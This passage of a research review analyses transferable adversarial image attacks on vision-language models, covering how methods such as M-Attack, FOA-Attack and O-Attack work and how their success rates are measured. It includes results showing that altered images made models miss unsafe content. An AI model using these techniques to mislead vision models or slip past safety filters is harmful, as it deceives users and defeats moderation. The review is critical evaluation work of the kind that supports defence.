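AnyAttack's images rarely work on current models. Nie and colleagues found that they had an average success rate of 2.1% on ten commercial models, with no model above 3.9%, while their own per-image attack averaged 77.1%. AnyAttack averaged 2.7% on 14 other widely used models. Jia and colleagues judge that earlier targeted attacks, including AnyAttack and AdvDiffVLM, have limited effect on advanced commercial models, partly because many of these attacks rely on one summary vector per image.

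Stricter scoring probably accounts for much of the drop from Zhang and colleagues' 31% and 38%. Nie and colleagues compare two independently written captions and require a similarity above 0.5. Newer victim models can't be the whole explanation, because AnyAttack reached only about 6% on the older GPT-4o in Lu and colleagues' test, even with a lower similarity threshold of 0.3.

Nie and colleagues gave all methods in their main test the same perturbation budget, which was also the one used to train AnyAttack. The target pictures shouldn't have hurt AnyAttack either, since they came from COCO, one of the datasets Zhang and colleagues used for fine-tuning.

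The surrogates were less evenly matched. AnyAttack learned from one CLIP encoder and two encoders trained on ImageNet, while the leading per-image attacks used at least three CLIP encoders, including the much larger ViT-G/14. Chain of Attack is an older method that optimises each image on the same small, weak CLIP encoder that AnyAttack started from. It averaged only 0.6% on the ten commercial models, no better than AnyAttack's generator.

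Per-image attacks are also easier to update. When a better surrogate appears, an attacker can add it to the loss and rerun the attack, but would have to retrain a generator. This is a practical disadvantage of generators, but it also means the published comparison is between a 2024 generator and attacks that include two more years of improvements.

Lu and colleagues' results give a better idea of how much reuse itself lowers the success rate. They rebuilt the standard universal attack with FOA-Attack's optimisation method, which their own attack also builds on. On GPT-4o, success fell from 93.0% for an image optimised individually to 61.7% for a universal pattern on a new photograph. This drop is substantial but far smaller than the gap between 77.1% and 2.1%, so most of AnyAttack's deficit probably comes from its surrogates and training objective. Training its decoder with the CLIP encoders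 and random crops that the leading per-image attacks use would test this directly.

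## How do attacks reach models whose encoder is unknown?

The makers of current commercial models don't disclose their vision encoders, so an attacker can't choose a matching surrogate. The strongest attacks of 2025 and 2026 still rely on a few public encoders, mostly versions of CLIP, and differ mainly in what they compute from those encoders.

### Why a better fit can transfer worse

Changes to a photograph can bring it closer to the target on a surrogate encoder in two ways. Some add features that most encoders would associate with pastries. Others exploit a quirk of the surrogate, such as an unusual response to a certain texture. Both raise the cosine similarity, so the loss can't distinguish between them.

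Suppose one altered image gains 0.2 from features that encoders share and 0.6 from the surrogate's quirks, while another gains 0.4 and 0.1. The first gains more on the surrogate (0.8 against 0.5), but on an encoder without those quirks it gains only 0.2 and the second gains 0.4.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* when they varied how an attack compares the two pictures. Comparing whole images gave the highest similarity to the target on the surrogates but the lowest success rate on the victim models. The success rate rose, and the similarity fell, when the attack compared cropped parts of the photograph instead.

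Li, Zhao and colleagues also examined failed images from three earlier attacks. The perturbation values were almost uniformly distributed, and the victim models often gave vague answers with words like "blurry" or "abstract". They put the share of vague answers at around 20%, but their counts range from 6% (AttackVLM on GPT-4o) to 76% (AnyAttack on Gemini 2.0). They conclude that the perturbations lacked detail. That is plausible, but the observation links vague answers to failed images without establishing the cause.

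### Crops and several encoders

Their own attack, M-Attack, crops the altered photograph at random in every step and enlarges the crop to full size. It then moves the crop's features towards those of the target picture:

$$\max_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{f,\,T_s,\,T_t}\;\cos\big(f(T_s(x')),\,f(T_t(x_t))\big)$$

Here $T_s$ and $T_t$ are random crops of the photograph and the target, and the attack averages over the surrogate encoders $f$. Each crop covers between half and all of the picture. Any two crops that each cover more than half must overlap, so successive steps change some of the same pixels and some new ones. The centre lies in most crops, and the changes become most detailed there.

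Cropping the photograph is essential, but the target can be cropped or whole. This fits the idea that cropping prevents overfitting, because a pattern that works only at one exact position or size will fail on the next crop.

The three surrogates are versions of CLIP that divide the picture into squares 14, 16 and 32 pixels wide. Li, Zhao and colleagues expect the small squares to contribute fine detail and the large ones to preserve the overall structure. Nie and colleagues later varied the number of encoders in O-Attack, which uses the same three. The average success rate on six commercial models was 81.4% with three encoders and between 60.0% and 74.9% with fewer. Adding a fourth encoder raised the rate only to 82.2%, perhaps because it had the same architecture as one of the others.

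### Matching the parts of two pictures

M-Attack still compares one summary vector per crop. FOA-Attack, introduced in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025), also compares the vectors for the separate image squares. It groups similar squares into clusters, then matches the photograph's clusters to the target clusters they should move towards.

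Optimal transport answers this by treating each cluster as a pile of material and finding the cheapest way to move all the piles. The cost $c_{ij}$ of matching cluster $i$ of the photograph to cluster $j$ of the target is 1 minus their cosine similarity. With $K$ clusters on each side, every cluster holds a share of $1/K$:

$$\min_{P\ge 0}\;\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,c_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j P_{ij}=\frac1K,\;\;\sum_i P_{ij}=\frac1K$$

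$P_{ij}$ is the amount moved from $i$ to $j$. Take two clusters per picture with these costs:

| | Pastries | Tablecloth |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Sand | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The dog and the pastries have the lowest cost of any single match, but pairing them leaves the sand to be matched with the tablecloth, and the average cost is $(0.2+0.9)/2=0.55$. Matching the dog with the tablecloth and the sand with the pastries lowers the average to $(0.3+0.4)/2=0.35$, so optimal transport uses those matches. The attack then changes the pixels to lower the costs of these matches. In practice, the algorithm adds a term that spreads each pile over several matches, which makes the problem quicker to solve.

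Jia and colleagues tested this component in IAU-FOA, their extension of the attack. The average success rate on six commercial models was 69.2% without local matching and 81.2% with ordinary optimal transport. This is good evidence that local features help, but it doesn't show that optimal transport is better than a simpler way of pairing them, because removing the matching also removed those features from the loss.

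A theorem in the same paper compares optimal transport with matching every cluster equally to every other. It shows that transport brings the victim closer to the target after one small gradient step if two assumptions hold. The surrogate must clearly separate right matches from wrong ones, and improving the right matches must also help on the victim. The second assumption takes for granted much of what a theory of transfer would have to explain. The first is also demanding, because with the published settings and ten clusters, every wrong match must have a transport cost at least 0.26 higher than that of the right one.

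### Steadying the crops

A drawback of random crops is that successive steps can move the same pixels in almost unrelated directions. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients of successive M-Attack steps in the area that both crops shared, and found a cosine similarity close to zero. Even when they held the target fixed, the similarity fell below 0.1 once the shared area was less than 80% of the area the two crops covered together.

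They attribute this largely to the fixed grid of squares in vision transformers, the type of network that CLIP's ViT encoders use. Shifting the crop by a few pixels changes the contents of every square. ResNet-50, which doesn't cut the image into squares, kept a similar gradient pattern when crops overlapped widely. This supports the explanation, although the two kinds of network also differ in other ways.

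M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients of several crops before each step. Write one crop's gradient as $g=\mu+\xi$, where $\mu$ is the average over all possible crops and $\xi$ is the deviation of this one. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single gradient and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between deviations, the variance for $K$ crops is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+\frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2$$

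With $\sigma^2=1$ and $\bar\rho=0.1$, the limit falls from 1 for a single crop to 0.19 for ten, but 100 crops lower it only to about 0.11. This fits the finding that ten crops were enough and that 100 added a little more. The second term measures correlated errors that averaging can't remove. Zhao, Li and colleagues interpret it as a direction the crops share, but $\mu$ already contains that direction.

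The target needs a different treatment. Cropping the photograph changes which pixels an update improves, whereas cropping the target changes the goal itself, since a crop of the pastry picture may show mostly tablecloth. M-Attack-V2 therefore alters the target only mildly and adds $P$ related pictures, such as other tables of pastries:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\ell\big(f(T_k(x')),\,y_0\big)+\frac{\lambda}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\ell\big(f(T_k(x')),\,y_p\big)\Big]$$

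The function $\ell$ measures how far apart two feature vectors are, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the related pictures. The vector $y_0$ contains the target's features, and $y_p$ contains those of a related picture. The attack also keeps a running average of past gradients and adds a fourth CLIP encoder.

Together, these changes raised the similarity between successive gradients to about 0.2. In a separate comparison by Nie and colleagues, M-Attack-V2 averaged 65.5% on ten commercial models, while M-Attack averaged 36.2%. The extra encoder probably explains little of this gap, because adding the same encoder to O-Attack gained only 0.8 points. Averaging crops probably explains more, because O-Attack's success rate rose from 71.7% to 81.4% when Nie and colleagues raised the number of crops from three to ten.

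### Encoders trained in different ways

All versions of CLIP learned by matching images to text, so they may share some quirks. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added two surrogates with different training. InternVL3-1B is a small VLM whose image features serve a language model, and DINOv2 learned from images alone.

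Their attack, MPCAttack, scales each model's features to length 1 and joins them into one long vector. InternVL3 also describes both pictures in words, and the attack mixes CLIP's features for those descriptions into its features for the pictures. Let $s_t$ be the cosine similarity between the joined features of the altered image and the target, and $s_o$ the similarity to the original photograph. Leaving out a factor that balances attraction and repulsion, the loss is

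$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{s_t/\tau}}{e^{s_t/\tau}+e^{s_o/\tau}}$$

The loss falls when the image moves towards the target and away from the original. Joining three feature vectors of length 1 makes $s_t$ the mean of the three separate cosine similarities, so each model's similarity has the same weight in every step. Li, Xu and colleagues write that joining the features lets the attack balance the three kinds of model adaptively, but only the sizes of the gradients can shift the balance.

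Removing any of the three kinds of encoder lowered the success rate, and removing CLIP lowered it most. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP2, another encoder trained on images and texts, also reduced transfer. Using a larger InternVL3 model improved transfer, while replacing DINOv2 with DINOv3 made little difference. Mixing in some text features worked better than using none. Combining different kinds of encoder clearly helps, but the choice of encoder also matters.

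### Looser matches and different light

Ordinary optimal transport has to match every part of the photograph in full, even a part that resembles nothing in the target. Suppose the transport cost from the dog is 0.2 to the pastries and 0.6 to the tablecloth, while the cost from the sand is 0.9 to either. The sand still holds half of the mass, so its poor match receives half of the weight in the local loss.

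IAU-FOA loosens this requirement for clusters without a good counterpart. It measures confidence by a cluster's highest similarity to any target cluster, which is 0.8 for the dog and 0.1 for the sand. The penalty for moving less than a cluster's full share is smaller when confidence is low. In this example, the published settings reduce the sand's share of the matching from 50% to about 3%.

In each step, the attack uses five versions of the photograph. It multiplies their brightness by 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, and their red, green and blue values by separate random factors between 0.5 and 1.5. Jia and colleagues want the pattern to work despite differences in exposure and in how services prepare an image. They also give more weight to encoders on which the similarity has just improved.

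| Version of IAU-FOA | Average ASR on six commercial models |
|---|---|
| Complete | 85.5% |
| Ordinary optimal transport | 81.2% |
| Equal weights for all encoders | 80.0% |
| No local matching | 69.2% |
| No changes of light and colour | 67.5% |

The last two drops are too large to be chance, but the differences of four to six points are less certain. Jia and colleagues tested each version on the same 100 pairs of images, and also used 100 pairs per model to choose the main settings. On 1,000 pairs, the complete attack averaged 75.0%, so the smaller test was evidently easier.

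Loosening all matches equally did no better than ordinary transport on three models (82.0% against 82.3%), while loosening them by confidence reached 86.0%. Replacing the changes of light and colour with Admix, an older method that also uses five altered copies, gave 81.8%, so most of the 18-point gain is possible without imitating lighting. Random encoder weights reached 81.7%, slightly better than equal weights, so some of the benefit of changing the weights may come from variation alone.

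### Late layers instead of only the last one

O-Attack uses the same three encoders as M-Attack but draws on more of their layers. An encoder processes an image in a series of layers, and CLIP's training compares images with texts only after the last one. Nie and colleagues asked whether earlier layers also arrange images and texts in similar ways.

They measured this with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two sets of features arrange the same items. With one row per item in the matrices $X$ and $Y$, and each column's mean subtracted,

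$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Suppose one model gives three pictures the values −1, 0 and 1, and another gives them −2, 0 and 2. The two sets of values differ only in scale, so their CKA is 1. A third model with the values 1, −2 and 1 has a CKA of 0 with both. CKA also works when the models' vectors have different numbers of entries.

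The comparison used 1,000 captioned COCO images and the last five layers of each model. In two CLIP surrogates, images and texts agreed across several late layers, and some earlier pairs of layers matched as well as the final pair or better. Agreement between surrogates and two open VLMs, LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL-3.5, also wasn't highest at the last layer. An attack that uses only the last layer may therefore miss features that the surrogate and victim share.

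O-Attack averages its scores over a block of late layers. The block contains the last 15 image layers and 5 text layers for the largest encoder, ViT-G/14, and the last 4 image layers and 2 text layers for the two smaller encoders. Nie and colleagues choose each block by comparing layers with the last layer of the same encoder, which doesn't test whether images and texts agree. For ViT-G/14, the 15 image layers also extend well beyond the five layers in their main comparison.

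For each random pair of crops, called a view, the attack computes two scores. The first is the similarity between the altered photograph and the target picture. The second, the text score, is the photograph's similarity to a caption of the target minus its similarity to a caption of the original. If an altered beach photograph scores 0.30 with the target caption about pastries and 0.22 with the original caption about a dog, its text score is 0.08. The captions change from step to step because the algorithm joins the beginning of one caption to the end of another.

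Dropout varies the surrogates themselves. It switches off a random selection of an encoder's internal connections and outputs, so that each step uses a slightly different version of the model. At step $t$ of $T$, with $t$ starting at 0, the algorithm draws the dropout probability from a range whose upper limit rises steadily:

$$p\sim\mathcal{U}(0,\bar p_t),\qquad \bar p_t=p_{start}+\frac{t}{T-1}\,(p_{end}-p_{start})$$

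The limit rises from 0.10 to 0.15 for ViT-G/14 and from 0.05 to 0.10 for the smaller encoders. The image first moves towards the target on fairly stable surrogates, then has to remain effective as the surrogates vary more.

Finally, O-Attack rewards a high average score and penalises differences between surrogates and views:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mu_v+\lambda_v\sigma_v^2+\alpha\big(-\mu_t+\lambda_t\sigma_t^2\big)$$

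$\mu_v$ and $\mu_t$ are the means of the image and text scores, and $\sigma_v^2$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are their variances. With three encoders and ten views, each mean and variance is computed from 30 values. The other symbols are fixed weights.

An image that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on three surrogates has a mean of 0.70 and a variance of 0.08. Another image scores 0.65 on all three. If the attack subtracts the variance from the mean with a weight of 1, the first image gets 0.62 and the second 0.65, so the attack favours the more consistent one. With a weight of 0.5, the first would score higher, at 0.66 to 0.65. An unusually good score on one surrogate raises the penalty as much as an equally unusual bad one.

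The ablation on six commercial models gives the effect of the parts. All versions in the table use the mean-minus-variance objective.

| Late image layers | Text guidance | Dropout | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 59.8% |
| no | yes | no | 60.7% |
| yes | no | yes | 64.2% |
| yes | yes | no | 71.2% |
| yes | yes | yes | 81.4% |

Removing text guidance from the complete attack lowers the success rate by 17.2 points, more than removing dropout does. But adding it to the simplest version, which uses the last image layer and no dropout, raises the rate by only 0.9 points. Text guidance helps mainly in combination with the other parts. One possible reason is that the captions keep the optimisation on the target's meaning while the layers and dropout vary everything else.

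The table has no version without the variance penalty, so the penalty's separate effect is unknown. M-Attack averaged 39.7% in the same comparison, 20 points below the simplest version of O-Attack, but O-Attack also uses more crops and updates the pixels differently.

The exact sizes of these effects are also uncertain. The reduced versions' success rates on each model are all whole percentages, so they may come from a test on only 100 images, while the complete attack's rates match those from the main test on 1,000. The gain from dropout also depends on the schedule. Three other schedules gave between 72.7% and 75.8%, only 1.5 to 4.6 points more than no dropout.

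PRAF-Attack, which Haobo Wang, Xiaorong Ma and colleagues (2026) presented in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, also uses layers before the last. It selects those whose gradients point in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the final features, averaged over all surrogates. Within these layers, it compares squares at the same position in both pictures and keeps the most similar 60%, which takes much less computation than optimal transport. Both attacks rely on agreement inside the surrogates, which the victim may not share.

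### Shared features or averaged-out quirks?

Two explanations for these gains may both be partly right. Encoders trained on similar pictures and captions may develop similar features, so an image with convincing pastry features on CLIP would also have them on other encoders. Li, Zhao and colleagues similarly expect VLMs to share some semantic features despite their different training. Alternatively, the remedies may work mainly by suppressing patterns that depend on one surrogate, one crop or one layer.

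The ablations are causal evidence about the attacks, because when researchers remove only the captions or only the crops, any change in success beyond sampling error comes from the removed part. But they don't show why the victim model responds. Dropout, for example, could help by exposing features the surrogate and victim share, or by making the surrogate's quirks harder to exploit.

The CKA results are correlational. They show that some layers represent ordinary COCO images similarly, but models can match on ordinary images and still respond differently to altered ones. Both victim models in that comparison are open, and LLaVA's encoder has traditionally been a version of CLIP. Outsiders cannot make the same measurement on a commercial model whose features are secret.

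Evidence for the role of training data is weaker still. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP2 changes the data, the training objective and the network together. Isolating the effect of the data would require victim models that differ only in their training data, and none of these studies trained such models. The 2023 InstructTA tests changed only the surrogate's encoder, so they are causal evidence that a matching encoder helps, but they don't explain transfer between different encoders.

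### What a shared public encoder exposes

An attacker who knows the encoder doesn't need surrogates. In August 2026, Zini, Addad and Kapusta tested the simplest attack of this kind on four open VLMs in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*. With full access to each model's own encoder, they used 50 steps to reduce the squared distance between the altered image's features and the target's. The 1,000 image pairs were random, so the source and target could be as different as a dog in a meadow and a bedside lamp.

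| Victim | Budget about 13 | Budget about 26 | Budget 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2% | 47.1% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4% | 27.7% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2% | 20.9% | 25.0% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

Untargeted attacks succeeded at least 93% of the time on all four models, so an attacker who knew the encoder could usually make the description wrong, but often couldn't choose what it said instead. Almost every targeted attack on Phi-3.5-Vision failed, even when each pixel value could change by up to a fifth of its range.

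The main advantage of attacking through the encoder was that it took less computation. The encoders contain between 1.6% and 18% of their models' parameters. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an attack through the encoder took about 100 seconds, while one through the whole model took more than 20 minutes and failed. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model has the same encoder as the 3B model, so computing the image wouldn't take longer for the larger model. Zini and colleagues argue that an attacker could use such images against any system with the same encoder, but they didn't test images on a second VLM.

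A shared encoder also helps an attacker less than these savings suggest. IAU-FOA's images succeeded on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model in 82.3% of cases with a budget of 16, although none of its five surrogates was a Qwen model. Zini and colleagues, who had full access to the encoder and used a larger budget, reached at most 25.0% on the small model. The tests used different target pictures and judges, so the gap isn't a precise measure, but it suggests that several good surrogates and a well-designed loss can help an attacker more than knowing the right encoder.

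## How often do transferred attacks succeed on current commercial models?

Recent tests on commercial models count an attack as successful if the victim model describes the altered photograph in roughly the same way as the target picture. The victim writes a caption for each image, and another language model, the judge, rates the captions' similarity from 0 to 1. Nie et al. and Haobo Wang et al. require a score above 0.5, while Jia et al. also accept exactly 0.5. If the judge tends to give round numbers, even this small difference could affect the results.

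### What a score of 0.5 means

Nie et al. and Haobo Wang et al. publish the same scoring instructions. The judge should give a higher score when both captions have the same main subject, and should ignore wording and minor details. Extra information in one caption shouldn't lower the score much unless it contradicts the other caption. Scores between 0.5 and 0.7 are for captions that share a subject but differ in perspective or leave out details.

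Suppose an attacker alters the beach photograph to resemble a picture the victim captions "A wooden table covered with pastries." The table lists four captions the victim might write for the altered photograph, with invented scores that fit the instructions.

| Caption of the altered photograph | Score | Success at 0.5 | Success at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cakes and pastries on a table." | 0.9 | yes | yes |
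| "A table of pastries with a dog beside it." | 0.6 | yes | no |
| "A dog waiting outside a bakery." | 0.4 | no | no |
| "A dog running on a beach." | 0.0 | no | no |

The caption that mentions both the pastries and the dog passes at 0.5, although a user reading it would still learn that there is a dog in the picture.

Real captions are often mixed in this way. In one of Nie and colleagues' examples, the original image shows a motorboat and the target image shows sheep in a grassy field. Claude 4.6 described sheep looking out of a red truck with a Yamaha boat on top, and Gemini 3.1 described sheep inside a Yamaha utility vehicle. The published examples don't include scores, but both captions name the target's main subject and would probably pass.

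The procedure rarely counts a failed attack as a success. Chain of Attack's images hardly ever work on current models, and it scored 0.0% on all six commercial models that Haobo Wang and colleagues tested. Captions of unrelated pictures therefore almost never reach 0.5, even though the same model writes both captions and may phrase them similarly.

### Other ways to score an answer

Older papers often used a CLIP score, the similarity between the CLIP text embeddings of the answer and the target text. It needs no judge and gives the same result every time. But even unrelated texts score about 0.3, as in the InstructTA experiments, so a large difference in meaning can change the score only slightly.

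Keyword matching is easier to interpret. Researchers list a few words for each target picture, as Lu and colleagues did for their universal patterns, and the score depends on how many appear in the caption. But it can overlook synonyms and near misses. When Nie and colleagues used a picture of geese as the target, Claude 4.6 wrote about geese and GPT-5.4 wrote about ducks. A search for "geese" would count only Claude's caption, while a judge model might accept both.

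InstructTA's yes-or-no judge compares the answer with a target text fixed in advance, so every victim has to match the same sentence. The newer procedure instead uses each victim's own caption of the target picture as the reference. If the model overlooks the woman in a target picture, its caption of the altered image doesn't need to mention her either. This is a fair test of whether the model treats the two images alike, but it is easier for an attack to pass than one that requires the model to produce text the attacker wrote.

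The newer tests also keep the captions short. Jia and colleagues limited them to 25 words and Haobo Wang and colleagues to 20, which leaves little room for conflicting details.

### Results up to autumn 2026

The table shows the main results for three attacks described in the previous section. Each uses 300 steps, a perturbation budget of 16 and 1,000 image pairs per victim model.

| Attack | Published | Victims | Average ASR | Lowest | Highest |
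|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAF-Attack | May 2026 | six commercial models | 75.1% | 60.8% (GPT-5.4) | 92.5% (GPT-4o) |
| O-Attack | September 2026 | ten commercial models | 77.1% | 62.3% (MiMo V2.5) | 85.7% (Grok) |
| IAU-FOA | October 2026 | six commercial models | 75.0% | 67.2% (GPT-5.4) | 82.2% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| IAU-FOA | October 2026 | five newer commercial models | 66.7% | 55.7% (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 81.2% (Gemini 3.7 Flash) |

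Jia and colleagues tested the five newer models in August 2026. IAU-FOA succeeded on 59.6% of images against GPT-5.6 Terra, 61.4% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 75.6% against Claude Opus 5. The best earlier attack, MPCAttack, averaged 45.2% on the same five models.

OpenAI's newer models resist these attacks better than its older ones. PRAF-Attack's success rate fell from 92.5% on GPT-4o to 60.8% on GPT-5.4, and that of the older M-Attack fell from 68.1% to 23.0%. IAU-FOA reached 69.6% on GPT-5.5 but averaged 58.9% on the three versions of GPT-5.6. Anthropic's and Google's models show no such trend. PRAF-Attack did better on Claude 4.7 (76.5%) than on Claude 4.6 (69.2%), and IAU-FOA did slightly better on Gemini 3.7 Flash than on Gemini 3.5 Flash (77.6%). These comparisons mix larger and smaller models, and outsiders can't tell whether a new encoder, different image processing or different training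 made GPT harder to attack.

Nie and colleagues describe four of the ten "commercial" models in the O-Attack results (Qwen 3.5, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.6V and MiMo V2.5) as open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, but tested all ten through an online service, as a customer would. The average doesn't depend on these four, since O-Attack succeeded about 81% of the time on GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Some of the tested models are smaller versions than their labels suggest. For example, "Gemini 3.1" is the Flash-Lite preview and "Claude 4.6" is Sonnet.

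The most resistant model in Nie and colleagues' tests, ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite, is not among the ten in the commercial group. O-Attack succeeded against it on 49.2% of images, and no other attack exceeded 23.4%. Nie and colleagues include it among 14 "widely used" models, on which O-Attack averaged 81.7%. Adding it to the commercial group would lower O-Attack's average there from 77.1% to 74.5%.

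Seed 2.0's captions also mentioned the alterations in several published examples. One described the image as "distorted" and "glitched" but still included the boats in the target picture, and another described the sheep picture as a surreal edit. Such captions give users some warning, but the model gets no credit for this in the similarity score.

Longer reasoning didn't lower the attack success rate in the one comparison with published figures. O-Attack succeeded on 64% of images when GPT-5.5 answered directly and on 70% when it used high reasoning effort. This difference is too small to show that reasoning makes the model more vulnerable.

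### When the answer is yes or no

Nie and colleagues also ran two tests that don't depend on a similarity score. In one, they altered images from UnsafeBench, a collection of safe and unsafe pictures, and asked models whether each picture fell into a given unsafe category. GPT-5.5 recognised 76.3% of the unsafe pictures before the attack and 9.1% after. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%.

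Making a model miss violence or nudity in a picture is closer to a practical harm than making it give a wrong caption, and the result is easy to check because each picture has a known label. It is also an easier goal for the attacker, because any harmless description will do. Some models described violent pictures as a decorated kitchen or people walking near a wall.

The other test used questions about 300 photographs. Average accuracy across six commercial models fell from 60.7% to 16.1%. This is a large drop, but a wrong answer doesn't necessarily fit the target picture.

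### Raising the bar from 0.5 to 0.8

Haobo Wang and colleagues scored the same captions at several thresholds. The table gives PRAF-Attack's success rates.

| Required score | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 | Claude 4.7 | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 92.5% | 60.8% | 70.2% | 76.5% | 75.1% |
| 0.6 | 81.4% | 40.8% | 50.5% | 60.0% | 57.0% |
| 0.7 | 73.7% | 31.8% | 41.3% | 49.6% | 47.9% |
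| 0.8 | 54.3% | 17.7% | 25.5% | 30.7% | 30.5% |

On GPT-5.4, about 70% of the attacks that pass at a threshold of 0.5 fail at 0.8. In most of these failures, GPT-5.4 evidently named the right subject but got much of the scene wrong or left it out.

The ranking of the attacks hardly depends on the threshold. On GPT-5.4, PRAF-Attack leads MPCAttack by 60.8% to 38.3% at a threshold of 0.5 and by 17.7% to 6.9% at 0.8, so its relative advantage is larger at the stricter threshold. But the choice of threshold matters a lot for judging how dangerous any of the attacks is.

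The drop is even steeper for VISTA, an October 2026 attack that uses models' responses to guide the changes. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), its success rate on Gemini 3.5 Flash falls from 85% at the loosest threshold tested to 29% at 0.8. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, it falls from 70% to 7%.

The right threshold depends on the attacker's goal. To get a harmful picture past a filter, a vaguely correct description of something harmless is enough, and 0.5 may even be too strict. A false medical report would have to name a specific finding and its location. A caption can score above 0.8 and still get those details wrong, because the judge is told to ignore fine details.

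A model can caption the same picture in different ways, so even two captions of the real target picture might not always score above 0.8. Some of the fall in success rate at strict thresholds may therefore come from ordinary variation in the captions. Comparing such pairs of captions would help show how high a perfect attack could score.

### Smaller budgets and smaller samples

Most of the high success rates come from tests with a perturbation budget of 16, and InstructTA reports that the changes are visible to the naked eye at that budget. Nie and colleagues repeated their test with smaller budgets on six commercial models.

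| Attack | Budget 8 | Budget 12 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 12.2% | 29.7% | 39.7% |
| MPCAttack | 34.3% | 60.2% | 69.7% |
| O-Attack | 47.7% | 67.3% | 81.4% |

Halving the budget lowers O-Attack's success rate by about 34 percentage points on average, but the drop varies a lot between models. The rate falls from 83.2% to 59% on Qwen 3.5 and from 79.7% to 25% on Kimi K2.5. An attacker who needs to avoid suspicion therefore has a much lower chance of success than the headline rate, and can't easily predict that chance for a particular service.

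The results for budgets 8 and 12 are all whole percentages, so they probably come from 100 images per model, while those for budget 16 come from 1,000. For a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 points with 100 images and about 3 with 1,000. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* reports that one version of VISTA succeeded on 64% of images against Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 54.2% to 72.7%.

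The choice of images can also affect the success rate, as IAU-FOA's higher average on its smaller test showed. Nie and colleagues' figures for small budgets may therefore be too high or too low, but a 34-point drop across six models is too large to be due to sampling chance.

### The same attack in different papers

O-Attack's 77.1% success rate and IAU-FOA's 66.7% aren't directly comparable because they were measured on different sets of models. Three victim models appear under the same name in the O-Attack, IAU-FOA and PRAF-Attack papers, and each paper also reruns M-Attack and MPCAttack on them. If the tests were equally hard, the rerun results should agree across the papers.

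| Victim | Attack | Nie and colleagues | Jia and colleagues | Haobo Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | M-Attack | 29.1% | 21.9% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | MPCAttack | 43.5% | 39.0% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | the paper's own | 77.2% | 67.2% | 60.8% |
| Claude 4.6 | M-Attack | 42.8% | 42.5% | 44.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | MPCAttack | 76.7% | 62.1% | 67.1% |
| Claude 4.6 | the paper's own | 81.6% | 74.4% | 69.2% |
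| Gemini 3.1 | M-Attack | 38.2% | 31.2% | 27.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 | MPCAttack | 77.6% | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 | the paper's own | 80.9% | 78.9% | 70.2% |

The M-Attack figures for Claude agree closely. Otherwise, Nie and colleagues' reruns are up to 15 points higher than the other two. Their test was apparently somewhat easier, which may explain part of O-Attack's lead over IAU-FOA.

A fairer comparison uses each attack's lead over MPCAttack within the same paper. On GPT-5.4, O-Attack leads by 33.7 points and IAU-FOA by 28.2. IAU-FOA has the larger lead on Claude (12.3 points to 4.9) and Gemini (11.4 to 3.3), but O-Attack has less room for a lead on these two models because MPCAttack already reaches about 77% on them in O-Attack's paper. It's unclear from these results which attack is stronger.

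The reruns aren't identical. Jia and colleagues gave M-Attack five surrogates, while Nie and colleagues used the original three. M-Attack did no better in Jia and colleagues' test, so the extra surrogates evidently didn't make up for other differences. Haobo Wang and colleagues don't specify which versions of Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 they used.

Results for FOA-Attack disagree much more. In Jia and colleagues' test, it succeeded on 34.0% of images against Gemini 3.5 Flash and 47.4% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* reports 84% and 20%. A looser threshold would raise both rates, so it can't explain why one is much higher and the other much lower. Sampling error can't explain the gap either, because the confidence interval around the 20% for Claude ends at 28.9%. The two tests must differ in the images, surrogates, prompts or services, and such differences can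 evidently change which model is more vulnerable to an attack.

### From 1% to 74% on LLaVA

The widest gap between published figures is in M-Attack's success rate. InstructTA reports that M-Attack succeeded on about 1% of images against LLaVA-1.5, while Nie and colleagues report 73.9% against LLaVA-1.6.

| | InstructTA's test | O-Attack's test |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.6, 7B version |
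| Budget | 8 | 16 |
| Surrogates | a gray-box setting built around the victim's known encoder | three CLIP encoders |
| Target | a text by GPT-4V, without the photograph it describes | a COCO photograph |
| Success | GPT-4 finds that the answer matches the target text | two captions by the victim score above 0.5 |

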